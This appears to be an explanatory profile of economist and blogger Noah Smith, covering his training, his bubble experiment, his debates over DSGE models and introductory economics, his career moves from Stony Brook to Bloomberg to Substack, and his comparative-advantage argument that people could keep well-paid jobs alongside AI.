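# Noah Smith: economist, blogger and columnist, and how he came to write about AI

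## How did Noah Smith become an economist and a blogger?

Noah Smith is an American economics writer who publishes Noahpinion, a newsletter about economics, technology and geopolitics. He trained as a physicist and then as an economist, taught finance at Stony Brook University in New York, and wrote columns for Bloomberg before turning to the newsletter full-time. In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, Smith describes himself as a center-left liberal and his blog as "techno-optimist", meaning he expects new technology to matter more than most people realize and usually to do good. In the 2020s he became a prominent commentator on AI. He has argued that people could keep well-paid work alongside AI, and in 2026 he grew much more afraid that it could enable a catastrophe.

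In outline, with the dates of the degrees as Wikipedia's *Noah Smith (writer)* gives them:

- 2003: bachelor's degree in physics, Stanford University
- 2006: plan to take an economics PhD and become a commentator
- 2011: early Noahpinion posts on Blogger, Google's blogging service
- 2012: PhD in economics, University of Michigan, then assistant professor at Stony Brook
- 2014: first column for Bloomberg
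- 2016: departure from Stony Brook to write for Bloomberg full time
- 2020: Noahpinion's move to Substack, a platform for paid newsletters
- 2021: departure from Bloomberg

### From physics to finance

Smith grew up in Texas. He told The Common Reader that in school he liked physics better than mathematics, which "wasn't real" to him, though he came to love proofs in college. He lived in Japan for three years before starting his doctorate.

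Smith later became a professor, but when he first thought of getting an economics PhD in 2006, he wanted to be a pundit. In *Life Update* (2016), a post on his blog Noahpinion, he recalled thinking that useful ideas were getting lost between the universities and public debate. He admired the economists Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman and the journalist Matt Yglesias for bringing some of those ideas to the public, and thought much more needed to be done. He then became absorbed in graduate school and, by his own account, forgot the plan entirely.

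Smith arrived at Michigan without having studied economics as an undergraduate. He began with macroeconomics, the study of economy-wide growth, recessions, inflation and unemployment. For his dissertation he moved to behavioral finance, which studies how psychology and error affect investors and asset prices, and found it "much more fun and satisfying than macro". His adviser was Miles Kimball, a macroeconomist. At Stony Brook, Smith joined the Center for Behavioral Finance. A profile on Podbean lists his research interests as experimental finance, behavioral finance and macroeconomics.

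### An experiment on bubbles

In *Herding and Speculation in Experimental Asset Markets*, a draft from September 2011, Smith tried to find out why people buy into bubbles. In a bubble, an asset's price rises steeply above its fundamental value and then crashes. The fundamental value is what the asset is worth based on the payments its owner can expect.

The draft compares two explanations of bubbles. In herding, traders buy because they take a rising price as a sign that the asset is worth more. In speculation, traders know that the price is too high but buy anyway, hoping to sell for even more. Telling the two apart requires knowing what traders believe, which real markets don't reveal. They don't reveal the fundamental value in advance either, which is why some economists doubt that bubbles exist at all.

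In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the asset's fundamental value. In 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed that small groups trading a simple asset produce large bubbles even when everyone knows the odds of each payment. In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott still found bubbles after banning resale, which rules out speculation. Many researchers concluded that the subjects were just confused about the asset. If so, their mistakes should shrink as they watch the payments come in. Noah Smith could test this because he asked his subjects each period what they thought the asset was worth. To his knowledge, no earlier bubble experiment had done so.

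He ran the sessions in July 2011 at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, with 83 subjects, most of them students. Each traded alone at a computer, at preset prices that their trades could not affect. The prices came from an experiment he had run at Michigan that June, in which groups had traded with one another. Isolating the traders gave him 83 separate observations, whereas a whole group counts as only one because its members influence one another. But it also meant the experiment could not show how a market forms its price.

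Each subject went through two markets of ten periods, starting each with 450 yen and five shares. In every period the subject could buy or sell at the posted price, and then each share paid a dividend of either 10 yen or nothing, at even odds. After the tenth dividend the shares vanished, with no final payout. A share was therefore worth only its remaining dividends, at an average of 5 yen apiece:

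fundamental value in period t = 5 × (11 − t) = 55 − 5t yen

At the start, with ten dividends to come, a share would return 50 yen on average. That fell to 25 yen in period 6, with five dividends left, and to 5 yen in period 10. Anyone who paid 50 yen in period 6 paid the most the share could return, and twice what it would return on average.

In the first market, the price began slightly above fundamental value, rose from period 3, peaked in period 5 and never came all the way back down. In the second, the price started at fundamental value, stayed flat as that value fell, and then declined late. Before each period, the subjects predicted that period's price, the price in period 10, and the total dividends that a share bought now would pay. Each prediction earned 25 yen minus 2 yen for every yen of error, so over the whole session subjects could earn about as much from predicting well as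 from trading well.

The subjects' mistakes about value grew as the price rose. In the first market, the number of subjects whose dividend estimates were arithmetically possible fell until period 6 and recovered only after the price had turned. Using regressions, Smith estimated that seeing the asset overpriced by an extra 10 yen roughly halved the odds that a subject would give a possible estimate in the next period. About a quarter of the subjects knew the exact value, and the price did not change their estimates. The growing mistakes count against simple confusion as the explanation, because confusion should have faded with experience. But all the subjects saw the same two price series, and the highest prices always fell in the middle periods, so something else about those periods could have contributed. The draft proposes a follow-up that shows different people different prices.

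Subjects mostly based their price forecasts on the last price. In the first market, when forecasting the next period's price, they put about 95% of the weight on the price they had just seen and the rest on their own previous forecast. Even those who understood the dividends throughout, and so knew what a share was worth, expected the price to stay roughly where it was rather than move to that value until the end, when a share would be worth 5 yen.

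Subjects bought at the start, traded little or sold somewhat near the peak, bought heavily just after it, and sold heavily only in the final period. They behaved much the same whether or not they understood the asset.

The experiment found no clear link between subjects' beliefs and their purchases. Among subjects who usually got the value wrong, a growing overestimate did not predict more buying in the first market and predicted only slightly more in the second. Among subjects who usually got it right, those who expected the price to rise in the next period bought more in the first market, as speculation would predict. But beliefs explained only about 6% of the variation in their trading, and the link disappeared by the second market. The 19 subjects who had seen charts of earlier markets, most of which were bubbles, did not speculate more than the others.

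Smith found the kind of belief that herding requires but did not show that it made anyone buy. This may be partly because of the experiment's design. Subjects chose a quantity at one posted price and were not asked the highest price they would pay, where inflated beliefs might have shown up. More broadly, the draft suggests that market prices, which economists usually credit with pooling what traders know, can also misinform them.

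### The blog and its quarrel with macroeconomics

Meanwhile, Smith had started to blog. The public was looking to economists for a way out of the Great Recession. In Noahpinion's *Feels Good to be Blogging Again*, he recalls that as "an angry economics grad student" he was well placed to join the debate. Much of his anger was about his own coursework.

*What I learned in econ grad school* (2011), on the blog Noahpinion, describes the first-year macroeconomics course that Smith took at Michigan before the crisis. Most of the course covered dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent an economy as households and firms that plan over time, face random shocks and trade in markets that all balance at the same time. The course spent a lot of time on an early type, the real business cycle model, in which booms and recessions are people's sensible responses to changes in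 technology.

Coming from physics, Smith had two complaints. The theories were full of mathematics but rarely let him calculate anything, and at the end of the course he would not have known how to forecast next month's unemployment. He also thought the theories were poorly tested. The course presented the real business cycle model as a success because, with suitably chosen parameters, it produced fluctuations about as large as the real ones. Smith thought this method, which economists call "moment matching", was hardly a test. When the crisis came, nothing from the course helped him explain the news. He blamed the senior economists and journal editors who set the standard, not the professor, who was preparing students for the job market as it was.

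A week later, Smith published a sequel on Noahpinion, *What I learned in econ grad school, Part 2* (2011), which was kinder to Michigan and harder on the field. The second-year course had covered recessions driven by weak demand and models that made real forecasts. It had also covered a paper by Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Kimball, in which improvements in technology cause short-run slumps, the opposite of what the real business cycle model predicts. Yet people kept using that model. When Smith asked why, one professor told him that it was "politically appealing" because it left no role for government. One professor's remark is thin evidence of a political motive, and a reader objected that most academic economists vote for Democrats. Smith's other explanation, that the DSGE framework is "a straitjacket", seems stronger. DSGE models become very hard to solve once they include more than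 one or two realistic complications, so the simplest ones get published, and in those, markets work well almost by construction.

Stephen Williamson, a macroeconomist at Washington University in St. Louis, responded on his blog, New Monetarism, with *Noah Smith should come to Wash U* (2011). He wrote that plenty of theory about banking and financial crises had existed before 2008, that his second-year students learned it, and that Smith had mistaken one first-year course for the field. The two then argued in the comments, where Smith made his case better than in either post. He said the trouble with economists' models was that "we reject too few", not that economists made too many. Williamson answered that anyone could reject all of them, since a model simple enough to understand has to be wrong about something, and that the debate was therefore about which models are useful. He added that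 he had seen such models improve policy first-hand.

In January 2014, Smith questioned the usefulness of DSGE models in a Noahpinion post, *If DSGE models work, why don't people use them to get rich?* The usual defense of these models rests on the economist Robert Lucas's argument, known as the Lucas critique, that patterns in past data can break down when people respond to a change in policy. Predicting a policy's effect therefore requires a model of the underlying behavior. Academics told Smith that this was why governments needed DSGE models but private forecasters did not.

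Smith thought this was wrong. If the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cuts interest rates, most investors expect faster growth and bid up stocks. A trader whose model correctly predicts that growth won't pick up can make a lot of money betting against those stocks. So a model that central banks can use to predict the effects of their policies should also be useful to traders. But everyone Smith called or emailed said they had never heard of a financial firm using one. Perhaps some of the models were right but traders couldn't tell which ones. Smith asked how policymakers could tell if traders couldn't.

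Marginal Revolution's *DSGE has Failed the Market Test* (2014) shared the argument approvingly with that blog's large readership. Chris House, who had taught Smith first-year macroeconomics, disagreed and restated the academic defense. Readers objected that the bank HSBC was advertising for a DSGE expert. Tony Yates, in a reply quoted by Bruegel's *Blogs review*, said that quite a few people in the private sector did build these models, because central banks used them and clients wanted to know what central banks would do next.

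The claim that nobody in finance used DSGE, which came from an informal survey, was therefore too strong, but Yates's explanation doesn't undermine Smith's main point. A bank can study the central bank's model to guess what the central bank will do next without believing that the model describes the economy. A commenter raised a better objection, suggesting that a model could be too imprecise to trade on and still help a policymaker reason about which way things will move.

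The same month, Noahpinion's *The equation at core of modern macro* (2014) went after a component that nearly all of these models share, the consumption Euler equation. In a simple form with two periods it reads:

u′(c₁) = β(1 + r) × E[u′(c₂)]

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption today and tomorrow, and u′ is the extra satisfaction from consuming a little more, which shrinks as consumption grows. The interest rate is r, β measures patience, and E marks an expectation. The left side is what a person gives up by saving one more unit, and the right side is what they expect to gain. When r rises, saving earns more, so people should consume less now relative to later.

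Economists can measure both consumption and interest rates, so they can test the equation against data. Smith described a 2006 paper in which Matthew Canzoneri, Robert Cumby and Behzad Diba used actual consumption to calculate the interest rate that the equation implies, then compared it with the rate on money market funds. The two rates tended to move in opposite directions, even under other common assumptions about people's preferences. Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba's own summary, which Bruegel quotes, is milder, saying that the two rates "are not highly correlated". Smith had heard of the paper from Martin Eichenbaum, a leading builder of DSGE models, who had said at a conference that he hoped to be rid of the equation one day. Smith wrote that one paper was not conclusive, but that economists should test the parts of their models as well as the final output.

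The economist Carola Binder replied in *On Euler Equations* (2014) that the equation holds whenever people plan optimally over time, not only in DSGE models. Dropping it therefore means giving up that assumption, adding constraints such as borrowing limits, or choosing unusual preferences. Andy Harless made the most serious objection, which was that the test assumes constant patience. If people sometimes grow less patient, they will want to spend more now, and their demand will push up interest rates. High rates and high spending would then occur together even if the equation were true. Smith replied to a reader who raised the same point that with "crazy preferences we can solve anything". Harless himself conceded something similar, that once preferences can shift, policy might shift them too. The models would then lose the protection from the Lucas critique that was their selling point.

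Smith also gave macroeconomists credit. In 2013 he wrote on Noahpinion that central banks were watching one DSGE model closely because it seemed to forecast better than some popular alternatives. In another Noahpinion post, *How macro answered its critics* (2014), he praised the profession for responding quickly to many of the attacks made on it since 2008, and dismissed the complaint that economists had failed to predict the crisis, because hardly anyone had.

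Economists kept using DSGE models after the quarrel. In 2017 Eichenbaum, Lawrence Christiano and Mathias Trabandt argued that there was no credible complete alternative, and pointed to the financial detail that modelers had added since the crisis. In their first draft, they called people who dislike DSGE "dilettantes", a line that Smith preserved on his blog, according to Bruegel's *The DSGE Model Quarrel (Again)*. Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022) still described DSGE models as the leading models in macroeconomics.

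The quarrel brought Smith readers. According to Wikipedia, he credits the blog's early success to better-known economists who read and linked to it, among them DeLong, Krugman and Mark Thoma, whose own blog directed readers to economics writing elsewhere. DeLong commented on the first graduate-school post to dispute another reader's claim that technology explained nearly all economic fluctuations. Kling quoted the post about traders in *DSGE and the market test* and noted that Thoma had pointed him to it. Krugman wrote in support of some of Smith's views as early as January 2012.

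Miles Kimball, who had his own blog, wrote articles with Smith, his former student, for the business news site Quartz. In INOMICS's *Economics Blogging Tips From Miles Kimball*, he said he was "very proud" to claim Smith as a former student. The Week's *Noah Smith* page lists pieces by Smith, then a professor at Stony Brook, on subjects as varied as trend-chasing in financial markets, the fall of the Ming dynasty and Japanese toilets. By May 2014 Smith had a column at Bloomberg, which became his full-time job two years later.

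## Why did he leave the university for Bloomberg, and Bloomberg for Substack?

Smith left Stony Brook because Bloomberg offered him a full-time version of the job he had wanted when he first considered a PhD. Five years later he left Bloomberg for his own newsletter, citing his health, a slower approval process, and an incident involving the Chinese Communist Party that he describes only in the paid part of a post.

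### The Bloomberg columns

Smith was still teaching when he began writing for Bloomberg View, the opinion section later renamed Bloomberg Opinion. According to Wikipedia, his first column was "Why Is Econ 101 So Bad?", published on May 22, 2014. RealClearMarkets' *Why Is Econ 101 So Bad?* (2014), an entry on a site that links to economic commentary, confirms the date but not that the column was his first.

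The column took his complaint about graduate macroeconomics, that nobody tested the theories properly, down to the introductory course. In a long extract, Noahpinion's *Econ 101 should have more empirics* (2014), Smith recalls a physics class he took at 15. The students launched metal balls at a piece of tape, and the balls landed where the mathematics had predicted. Smith, who was obsessed with the fall of Constantinople, decided that this was how the Turkish gunners had brought down its walls. (He learned later that they had found their range by trial and error.)

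About a decade later, he taught himself economics from *Principles of Economics*, a textbook by the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw, and four years later he was teaching from it. The course covered theories of trade, monopoly and lending but offered almost no evidence for them. He showed his students a few empirical papers, which they mostly ignored. He thought they had good reason, since nothing empirical was on the tests.

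Smith wanted undergraduates to learn how to tell whether a theory is right. Mankiw disagreed, in a reply quoted in Mike Norman Economics' *Noah Smith and Greg Mankiw* (2014). He thought teachers should explain where economists disagree and why, but doubted that beginners could judge the competing studies. He thought a first course should teach basic concepts, such as supply and demand, that would make students "more perceptive readers of the newspaper".

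Mankiw was probably right about the disputed studies, which economists also disagree about. Smith's physics class had the easier task of letting students watch one theory pass one test. Economists can seldom run such a clean test. One reader of Smith's post joked that he would get to work once someone gave him 100 identical global oil markets. Another suggested teaching the results of laboratory experiments, Smith's own field.

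Smith also thought economists told the public too little. In a May 2015 Japan Times column, Smith (2015) supported the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed trade agreement among 12 countries, and said free trade had been good for most Americans over the past century. But he objected to how Mankiw had defended free trade. Trade can raise a country's total income while most of its people lose, if the gains go to a minority and nobody compensates the rest. Introductory textbooks teach this, and Smith complained that Mankiw hadn't thought the public needed to hear it.

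### The argument over Econ 101

In November 2015 Smith returned to the subject in a Bloomberg column headlined "Most of What You Learned in Econ 101 Is Wrong". He gave two examples. Simple supply and demand predicts that a higher minimum wage will quickly put low-paid workers out of a job, but studies of actual increases had mostly found very small immediate effects. Simple theory also predicts that welfare makes people work less. Studies had usually found that this effect was small too, and in Uganda, grants to poor people who wanted to improve their skills had led them to work much more. In a reprint in Financial Advisor, Smith warned that future business leaders who learn that welfare encourages laziness may block policies that would help the poor.

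In a 2015 reply on Econlib, an economics commentary site, the economist David Henderson pointed out that Smith had called most of Mankiw's textbook wrong without naming one error. On the minimum wage, Mankiw had written that a 10% increase typically reduces teenage employment by 1% to 3%. Small effects in the expected direction don't contradict that estimate, though Henderson allowed that newer studies might require Mankiw to soften the numbers.

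On welfare, Henderson accused Smith of attacking a straw man. Mankiw's example was an imaginary program that guarantees everyone $15,000 a year and takes away a dollar of benefit for every dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 under this program ends up with the same $15,000 as someone who earns nothing, so there is little reason to work. The cash grants in Smith's studies presumably didn't shrink as people earned more, so the studies don't show how such a program would affect work. The article Smith had linked to even supported Mankiw. It reported that Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a former US program that did withdraw benefits dollar for dollar, had cut recipients' working hours by 10% to 50%.

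Smith replied within days, in Noahpinion's *Econ 101 and data* (2015). He called the headline, which Bloomberg had chosen, "catchy but inaccurate", and said that "right" and "wrong" were unhelpful words for theories like these. A theory can correctly predict the direction of an effect and still explain very little of what happens. Minimum wages, for example, may reduce employment but account for hardly any of the differences in employment between places or years. Smith worried that students who study a theory in detail, but see the evidence only in a brief aside, would assume that the theory explains much more than it does, and that others would stop trusting economics altogether. He wanted first-year students to run regressions, which estimate from data how one quantity changes with another.

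He also defended the welfare example. He argued that if a program takes back every dollar people earn, simple theory implies that it should leave their incomes unchanged, yet AFDC raised them somewhat. He reasoned that some other factor must be involved, and mentioned the stigma of claiming benefits, which introductory theory leaves out.

Henderson was right about the textbook. Smith could disown the headline, but the column itself had said of Mankiw's book that "Most of what's in it is probably wrong." In his reply, Smith called Mankiw's books excellent and his personal favorites.

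Smith's point about teaching holds up better. One reader objected that economics students learn to handle data in a separate course. Another answered that most Americans who take Econ 101 aren't economics majors, so many of them never take another economics course. Peter Dorman, who commented on the same post, had already written introductory textbooks of the kind Smith wanted, one of which takes students through a regression in an early chapter. More than a year later, Dorman saw no sign that anyone was following his example.

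### Leaving Stony Brook

By the time of this exchange, Smith had stopped teaching. In about the spring of 2015, Bloomberg View had asked him whether he might work for it full time. He took a year's leave from Stony Brook, partly to finish some research and partly to decide, but kept advising students. Early in 2016 Bloomberg made him what he called "a very nice offer", and on April 25 he announced on Noahpinion that he had accepted. He would leave the university on August 15.

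He said he left mainly because he had long planned to become a pundit. He thought commentators had become better since 2006 at bringing academic ideas to the public, but still had much to do. The job also let him live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he had more friends than anywhere else.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that he was escaping academic life. He said he had enjoyed it, praised his department as friendlier than almost any other he had seen, and encouraged job candidates in behavioral finance to apply for his post. He still recommended the economics PhD to "a whole lot of people", though he warned graduate students against taking his own "weird and unusual" career as a model. When a reader asked whether he was giving up the chance to return, he said he would like to keep doing research. When another urged him to keep up with academic work, he replied that it was much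 of what Bloomberg wanted him to write about.

### A side project on Substack

Over the next few years, Smith blogged less and put more of his commentary on Twitter. In November 2020 he revived Noahpinion on Substack. In his launch post, he called Twitter "a dumpster fire" and said that a blog gave readers time to think and writers room for nuance.

He was "definitely not giving up" what he called his awesome job at Bloomberg, and he promised that his writing on economic policy would appear only at Bloomberg. The newsletter was for everything that didn't fit in his column, which ran to about 800 words and addressed a general audience in a more professional voice than his natural one. On Substack he could write at length, go into the technicalities of economic research, answer other people's posts, and use photos and videos. He could also write about politics, culture and science fiction,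 which he said Bloomberg didn't want from him.

The wider range suited him because by 2020 he believed the big problems were less clearly economic than they had been during the Great Recession. He pointed to American social unrest since 2014, cultural change sped up by social media, and the rise of China. Economics still mattered to all of these, but he thought it was only one way to understand them.

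### Leaving Bloomberg

Smith left Bloomberg in late 2021, about a year after launching his Substack newsletter. He explained why in a September 2025 newsletter post. *Why Noah Smith left Bloomberg Opinion* (Roush, 2025) reproduces the explanation on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism.

He left Bloomberg for two reasons that he called mundane. That summer he had developed chronic migraines that limited his screen time to about four hours a day, so he had to choose between his job and what he still called his hobby. Bloomberg Opinion had also changed management, and his pitches now needed more layers of approval, which made it much harder to write as much as he was used to.

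The third was that in May 2021 he "became involved in an incident between Bloomberg and the Chinese Communist Party". Only paying subscribers can read Smith's description of the incident, and Roush's report stops at the same sentence. So there is no public account of what happened or how much it influenced his decision.

All three reasons come from a post Smith wrote about four years after the event. The complaint about approvals also matches an opinion he had already published in February 2025, that opinion writers need far less editing than reporters and that good ones do best with none. That opinion may have affected which parts of the story he stressed, though it doesn't make his memory of Bloomberg wrong. The newsletter's income must have mattered too. On his page about the newsletter, Smith credits his paid subscribers with making it a full-time job.

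### How the newsletter works

Noahpinion publishes about five posts a week. Roughly three are free to read, on the web or by email, and the other two are for paying subscribers. When Smith launched the newsletter, he expected to write a couple of posts a week and eventually put most of them behind the paywall. New readers find a newsletter through its free posts, so giving away more than half of them may be good business as well as generosity.

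The best available audience figures are rough. An undated YesPress profile lists more than 414,000 subscribers, including free readers. Reletter's *Noahpinion*, a newsletter directory entry, puts the number of paying subscribers in the "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000, at least about one subscriber in twenty pays. Reletter had counted 1,389 issues by late 2026, or four to five a week since the launch.

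Smith thinks newsletters succeed by publishing this often. Ben Thompson and Byrne Hobart, who write newsletters about business and technology, told him so when he started. He says Substack favors people who have a lot to say and don't polish it much.

Smith is a center-left liberal who wants everyone to have enough food, housing and health care. He doesn't think America needs a revolution, and he thinks its biggest economic problem is that it doesn't build enough. Abroad, he worries most about the spread of authoritarian government. He cites the Covid vaccines and the falling cost of green energy, or at least its promise to limit climate change, as evidence for his techno-optimism.

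According to Wikipedia, Smith moved to the right on some issues in the mid-2020s. It cites a 2024 post against identity politics and one from April 2025 titled "I owe the libertarians an apology". He continued to criticize the Trump administration. He also favors more government involvement in manufacturing, mainly through subsidies, than most libertarians would accept, because he thinks the United States needs factories for its defense.

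### The New York Times and Paul Krugman

Paul Krugman stopped writing his New York Times column in December 2024, after almost 25 years. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that the paper had wanted him to give up his newsletter or write less often (*Paul Krugman on Leaving the New York Times*, 2025). According to Wikipedia, the Times then asked Smith to replace him, and Smith refused because he wrote better without editors.

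Wikipedia's source is a recorded conversation between Smith and Paul Krugman from February 2025. Smith's written summary, in *Paul Krugman and Noah Smith have a chat*, covers Krugman's departure and argues against editing opinion writers, but doesn't mention an offer. Refusing one would fit Smith's views, but the offer itself needs better evidence, such as a statement from the Times.

It would have been surprising if he had turned the offer down. In Noahpinion's *How Paul Krugman changed the public face of economics*, Smith recalls a friend in graduate school telling him that he should start a blog and could be the next Krugman. Smith replied that there was no possible way. Two years later, by his account, Krugman launched Smith's writing career.

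Smith's experience at Bloomberg partly supports his case against editors, since Bloomberg's headline made the Econ 101 column sound cruder than he intended. But Smith himself wrote the sentence that Henderson attacked, and a stricter editor might have asked him to name an error in Mankiw's book.

### Japan and Coral Capital

In 2025 the Japanese publisher Nikkei BP released Smith's book on Japan's economy, *Weebs Will Save Japan*, which he also calls *The Weeb Economy*. A "weeb" is a foreigner who loves Japanese culture. Smith argues that Japan can revive its economy by attracting more foreign investment, and that its cultural appeal and manufacturing skill can help. His next book is about Japan's national security and its defense technology companies.

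On October 27, 2026, Smith (2026) announced in *Roundup #90* that he had "a new side gig" as a venture partner at Coral Capital, a Tokyo venture capital firm that had helped promote the book. According to KNect365's *James Riney*, an undated conference profile of Coral's chief executive, the firm manages about $300 million and invests in Japanese startups. Smith said the role was "less prestigious than it sounds" and that he would write a few blog posts and introduce the firm to people in the United States.

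The title of venture partner can mean more than this at Coral. Riney (2025), in *Rie Yano Joins Coral Capital as Venture Partner to Power US-Japan Expansion*, announced that Yano, an entrepreneur, was joining the investment team. Smith did not mention any role in choosing investments.

The role still gives him an interest in some of what he writes about. Coral profits when the companies it backs become more valuable, and American investment in Japan would help raise their value. Smith said he took the job to encourage that investment and to help strengthen Japan's defenses. In its announcement, Coral named defense, energy, robotics and "physical AI" (AI that operates machines) among the main investment themes of the next decade. His writing on Japan, defense technology and parts of the AI industry could therefore affect the firm's prospects.

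Smith announced the role but did not say what Coral pays him or whether he has a stake in its funds. As Coral pointed out, he had been arguing for foreign investment in Japan long before he joined, so the job can't explain why he holds that view, though it could make the view harder to give up.

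## Why does he think people could keep well-paid jobs alongside advanced AI?

Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs because the supply of AI will be limited. Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, people will profit most by using it where it adds the most value. That leaves other work for people, and a society that AI has made rich could pay them well for it. He made this case most fully in March 2024, though he had sounded gloomier a decade earlier.

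### Robots in The Atlantic

In his 2013 Atlantic article *The End of Labor*, Smith described a student who asks whether an economy is "efficient" if one person has everything and everyone else dies. The professor has to say yes, because to an economist the word only means that no gains from trade remain. Smith wrote that this outcome couldn't happen for most of modern history because nearly everyone was born with the ability to work and could sell their labor.

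Workers had long received about two-thirds of the income in rich countries, and the owners of capital one-third. By 2013 the workers' share had fallen to around 60% or lower. Smith gave two possible reasons. One was that China's entry into world trade had roughly doubled the labor available to multinational companies, which would hold wages down until China built up its own capital. The other was that machines had started to replace human thinking, whereas earlier machines had made workers more productive. You would be "as obsolete as a horse" if a $5 robot could do everything you do, only better.

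His remedy was to spread the ownership of capital. He wanted to make small businesses easier to start and to give large companies incentives to sell shares to the public. In the extreme case, the government would buy every citizen a diversified stock portfolio when they turned 18 and prevent them from selling it right away. People whose labor lost value to robots would then gain as shareholders.

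The MIT economist David Autor cited the article as if Smith expected the end of labor. In *A slight clarification about the "end of labor"* (2014), Smith replied that he considered it "one possibility among many", worth preparing for even if unlikely, and that The Atlantic had picked the title. But Smith had also made it sound like a forecast when he announced the article on Noahpinion. His post, *New Atlantic column* (2013), described the subject as preventing extreme inequality "after most human tasks are replaced by automation".

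Smith was more worried in his 2013 article than in his later ones, but mainly about how a rich society would divide its income. Even then, he wrote that there would always be something for humans to do for money, because people, unlike horses, own property and sign contracts. Workers could also earn more while receiving a smaller share of total income. If their share fell from 60% to 20% while income per person rose tenfold, the average worker would earn more than three times as much.

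His view of politics changed more. In 2013 he warned that extreme inequality "always leads to disaster". By 2024 he thought that the student's scenario was fun to bring up in class but that real societies "seem not to allow this".

### "Autocomplete for everything"

Around the start of December 2022, Smith published *Generative AI*, a post he wrote with an OpenAI engineer who writes as Roon. They predicted that AI would take over tasks, not whole jobs. They drew on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation can make workers better at their existing tasks, move them to different tasks, or create new tasks. Workers gain or lose depending on which effect is largest.

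Their examples were the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of a program, and the image generator Midjourney, which offered four rough pictures to choose from and often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They expected most creative work to follow a "sandwich" pattern, in which a person gives the AI a prompt, the AI offers options, and the person picks one and edits it. Smith imagined typing his columns as bullet points, having an AI write them out in his style, then fixing the result.

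The post gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that AI and people were good at different things, so they would work well together. That was a fair description of the tools of 2022, but the argument gets weaker as AI improves, and Smith and roon said they couldn't rule out that later systems would be better than people at everything. The second reason was comparative advantage, which doesn't require people to be better than AI at anything. Smith built his later argument on comparative advantage.

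The AI writer Alberto Romero answered them two weeks later in *Generative AI* (Romero, 2022). His subtitle, "My Enhancement, Your Replacement", points to a gap in their first reason. If Copilot lets one programmer do the work of two, the second may lose their job unless cheaper software makes customers want about twice as much of it.

### AI and scientific discovery

Smith's hopes for pay depend on AI making society much richer. *The Third Magic*, his New Year's essay for 2023 on Noahpinion, explains why he thought it might. He credited human progress to two ways of learning about the world. The first was history, by which he meant any knowledge people record in language, from family trees to instructions for making bronze. The second was science, which finds simple laws that apply far beyond the experiment that revealed them. But science has found few such laws in language, psychology and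 most of macroeconomics.

AI could be the third. Given enough data, it can predict things too complicated for anyone to sum up in a law. An incomplete list of the rules of English fills more than 1,700 pages, yet ChatGPT could follow those rules in new conversations. Google's AlphaFold had overtaken traditional methods of predicting protein shapes.

Smith had once complained that his macroeconomics course didn't teach him to forecast anything, and he hoped AI could help economists do so. He cited a study in which Khachiyan and colleagues used neural networks to predict local economic growth from satellite images. For squares of land 1.2 or 2.4 kilometers wide, their model explained 85% to 91% of the variation in levels, but only 32% to 46% of the variation in changes over a decade. Predicting changes matters more for forecasting growth, and there the model still explained three to four times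 as much of the variation as a common method that uses the brightness of lights at night.

In *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity & Progress?*, DeLong (2025) recalled calling the essay possibly the best thing he read in 2022, though he counted five or six magics instead of three. When Smith reposted the essay in 2025, he added a fear that humanity would be "infantilized" by having to rely on a technology that nobody fully understood and that failed unpredictably.

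He didn't expect growth to explode soon. According to Empiricrafting's *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he thought even modest AI could help counter stagnation when new ideas were getting harder to find, but that land use and energy would slow its effect on physical production. He also didn't think investors expected 20% growth a year. If they did, people would borrow against their future wealth, and interest rates would soar. This reasoning resembles the consumption Euler equation, which Smith had criticized in 2014 because it fit the data badly. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence, by his own earlier argument, about what investors expect from AI.

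### The argument of March 2024

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, began with the common argument that automation has been destroying tasks for centuries, yet new ones keep appearing. He added that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. He granted that AI may someday be better than humans at every conceivable task, but argued, without relying on this history, that most people could have good jobs even then.

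Comparative advantage means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost, that is, by giving up less of something else. People often confuse it with being better than someone else at the task. Smith illustrated the idea with an example from Mankiw's textbook that he had already used in the joint post with Roon. A venture capitalist named Marc types faster than any secretary, but he hires one anyway because his hours are limited and typing would take time away from deals.

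AI has a similar limit, which is compute, the computing power it needs to run. However much compute there is, its owners have to choose what to use it for. Smith supposed that one unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The two ways of dividing the work give:

AI as engineer, human as doctor: $2,000 + $200 = $2,200

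AI as doctor, human in another job: $1,000 + the value of the other job

Using the AI as a doctor earns $1,000 an hour but gives up the $2,000 it could earn elsewhere, a loss of $1,000. To outweigh that loss and the $200 an hour she would no longer produce as a doctor, the human would have to produce more than $1,200 an hour at something else. Smith assumed her next-best work was worth much less than her work as a doctor, so she keeps seeing patients even though the AI is five times better at it.

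The example shows who should do which job, but not how much the job pays. Smith's case for high wages depends on economic growth. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, income per person could reach $10 million, and people that rich won't think twice about paying $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor.

The argument depends on AI being limited by something that doesn't also limit people. Compute meets that condition because human brains don't use any, but energy doesn't because both AI and people need it.

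### Horses and other caveats

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but Smith explained that they competed with cars for urban land and people's time. Once cars could use these more profitably, people sent the horses to the glue factory. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the full version of the post on Noahpinion, Smith wrote that something similar could happen to humans if AI's owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. As precedents, he cited agribusiness, which takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short, and cash crops, which are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

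He expected governments to step in before people starved, by taxing AI's owners or restricting its use of resources. He also thought this might not be necessary, because compute is hard to make even with plenty of energy. As evidence he cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a more expensive factory can also produce far more computing power, so compute can still get cheaper.

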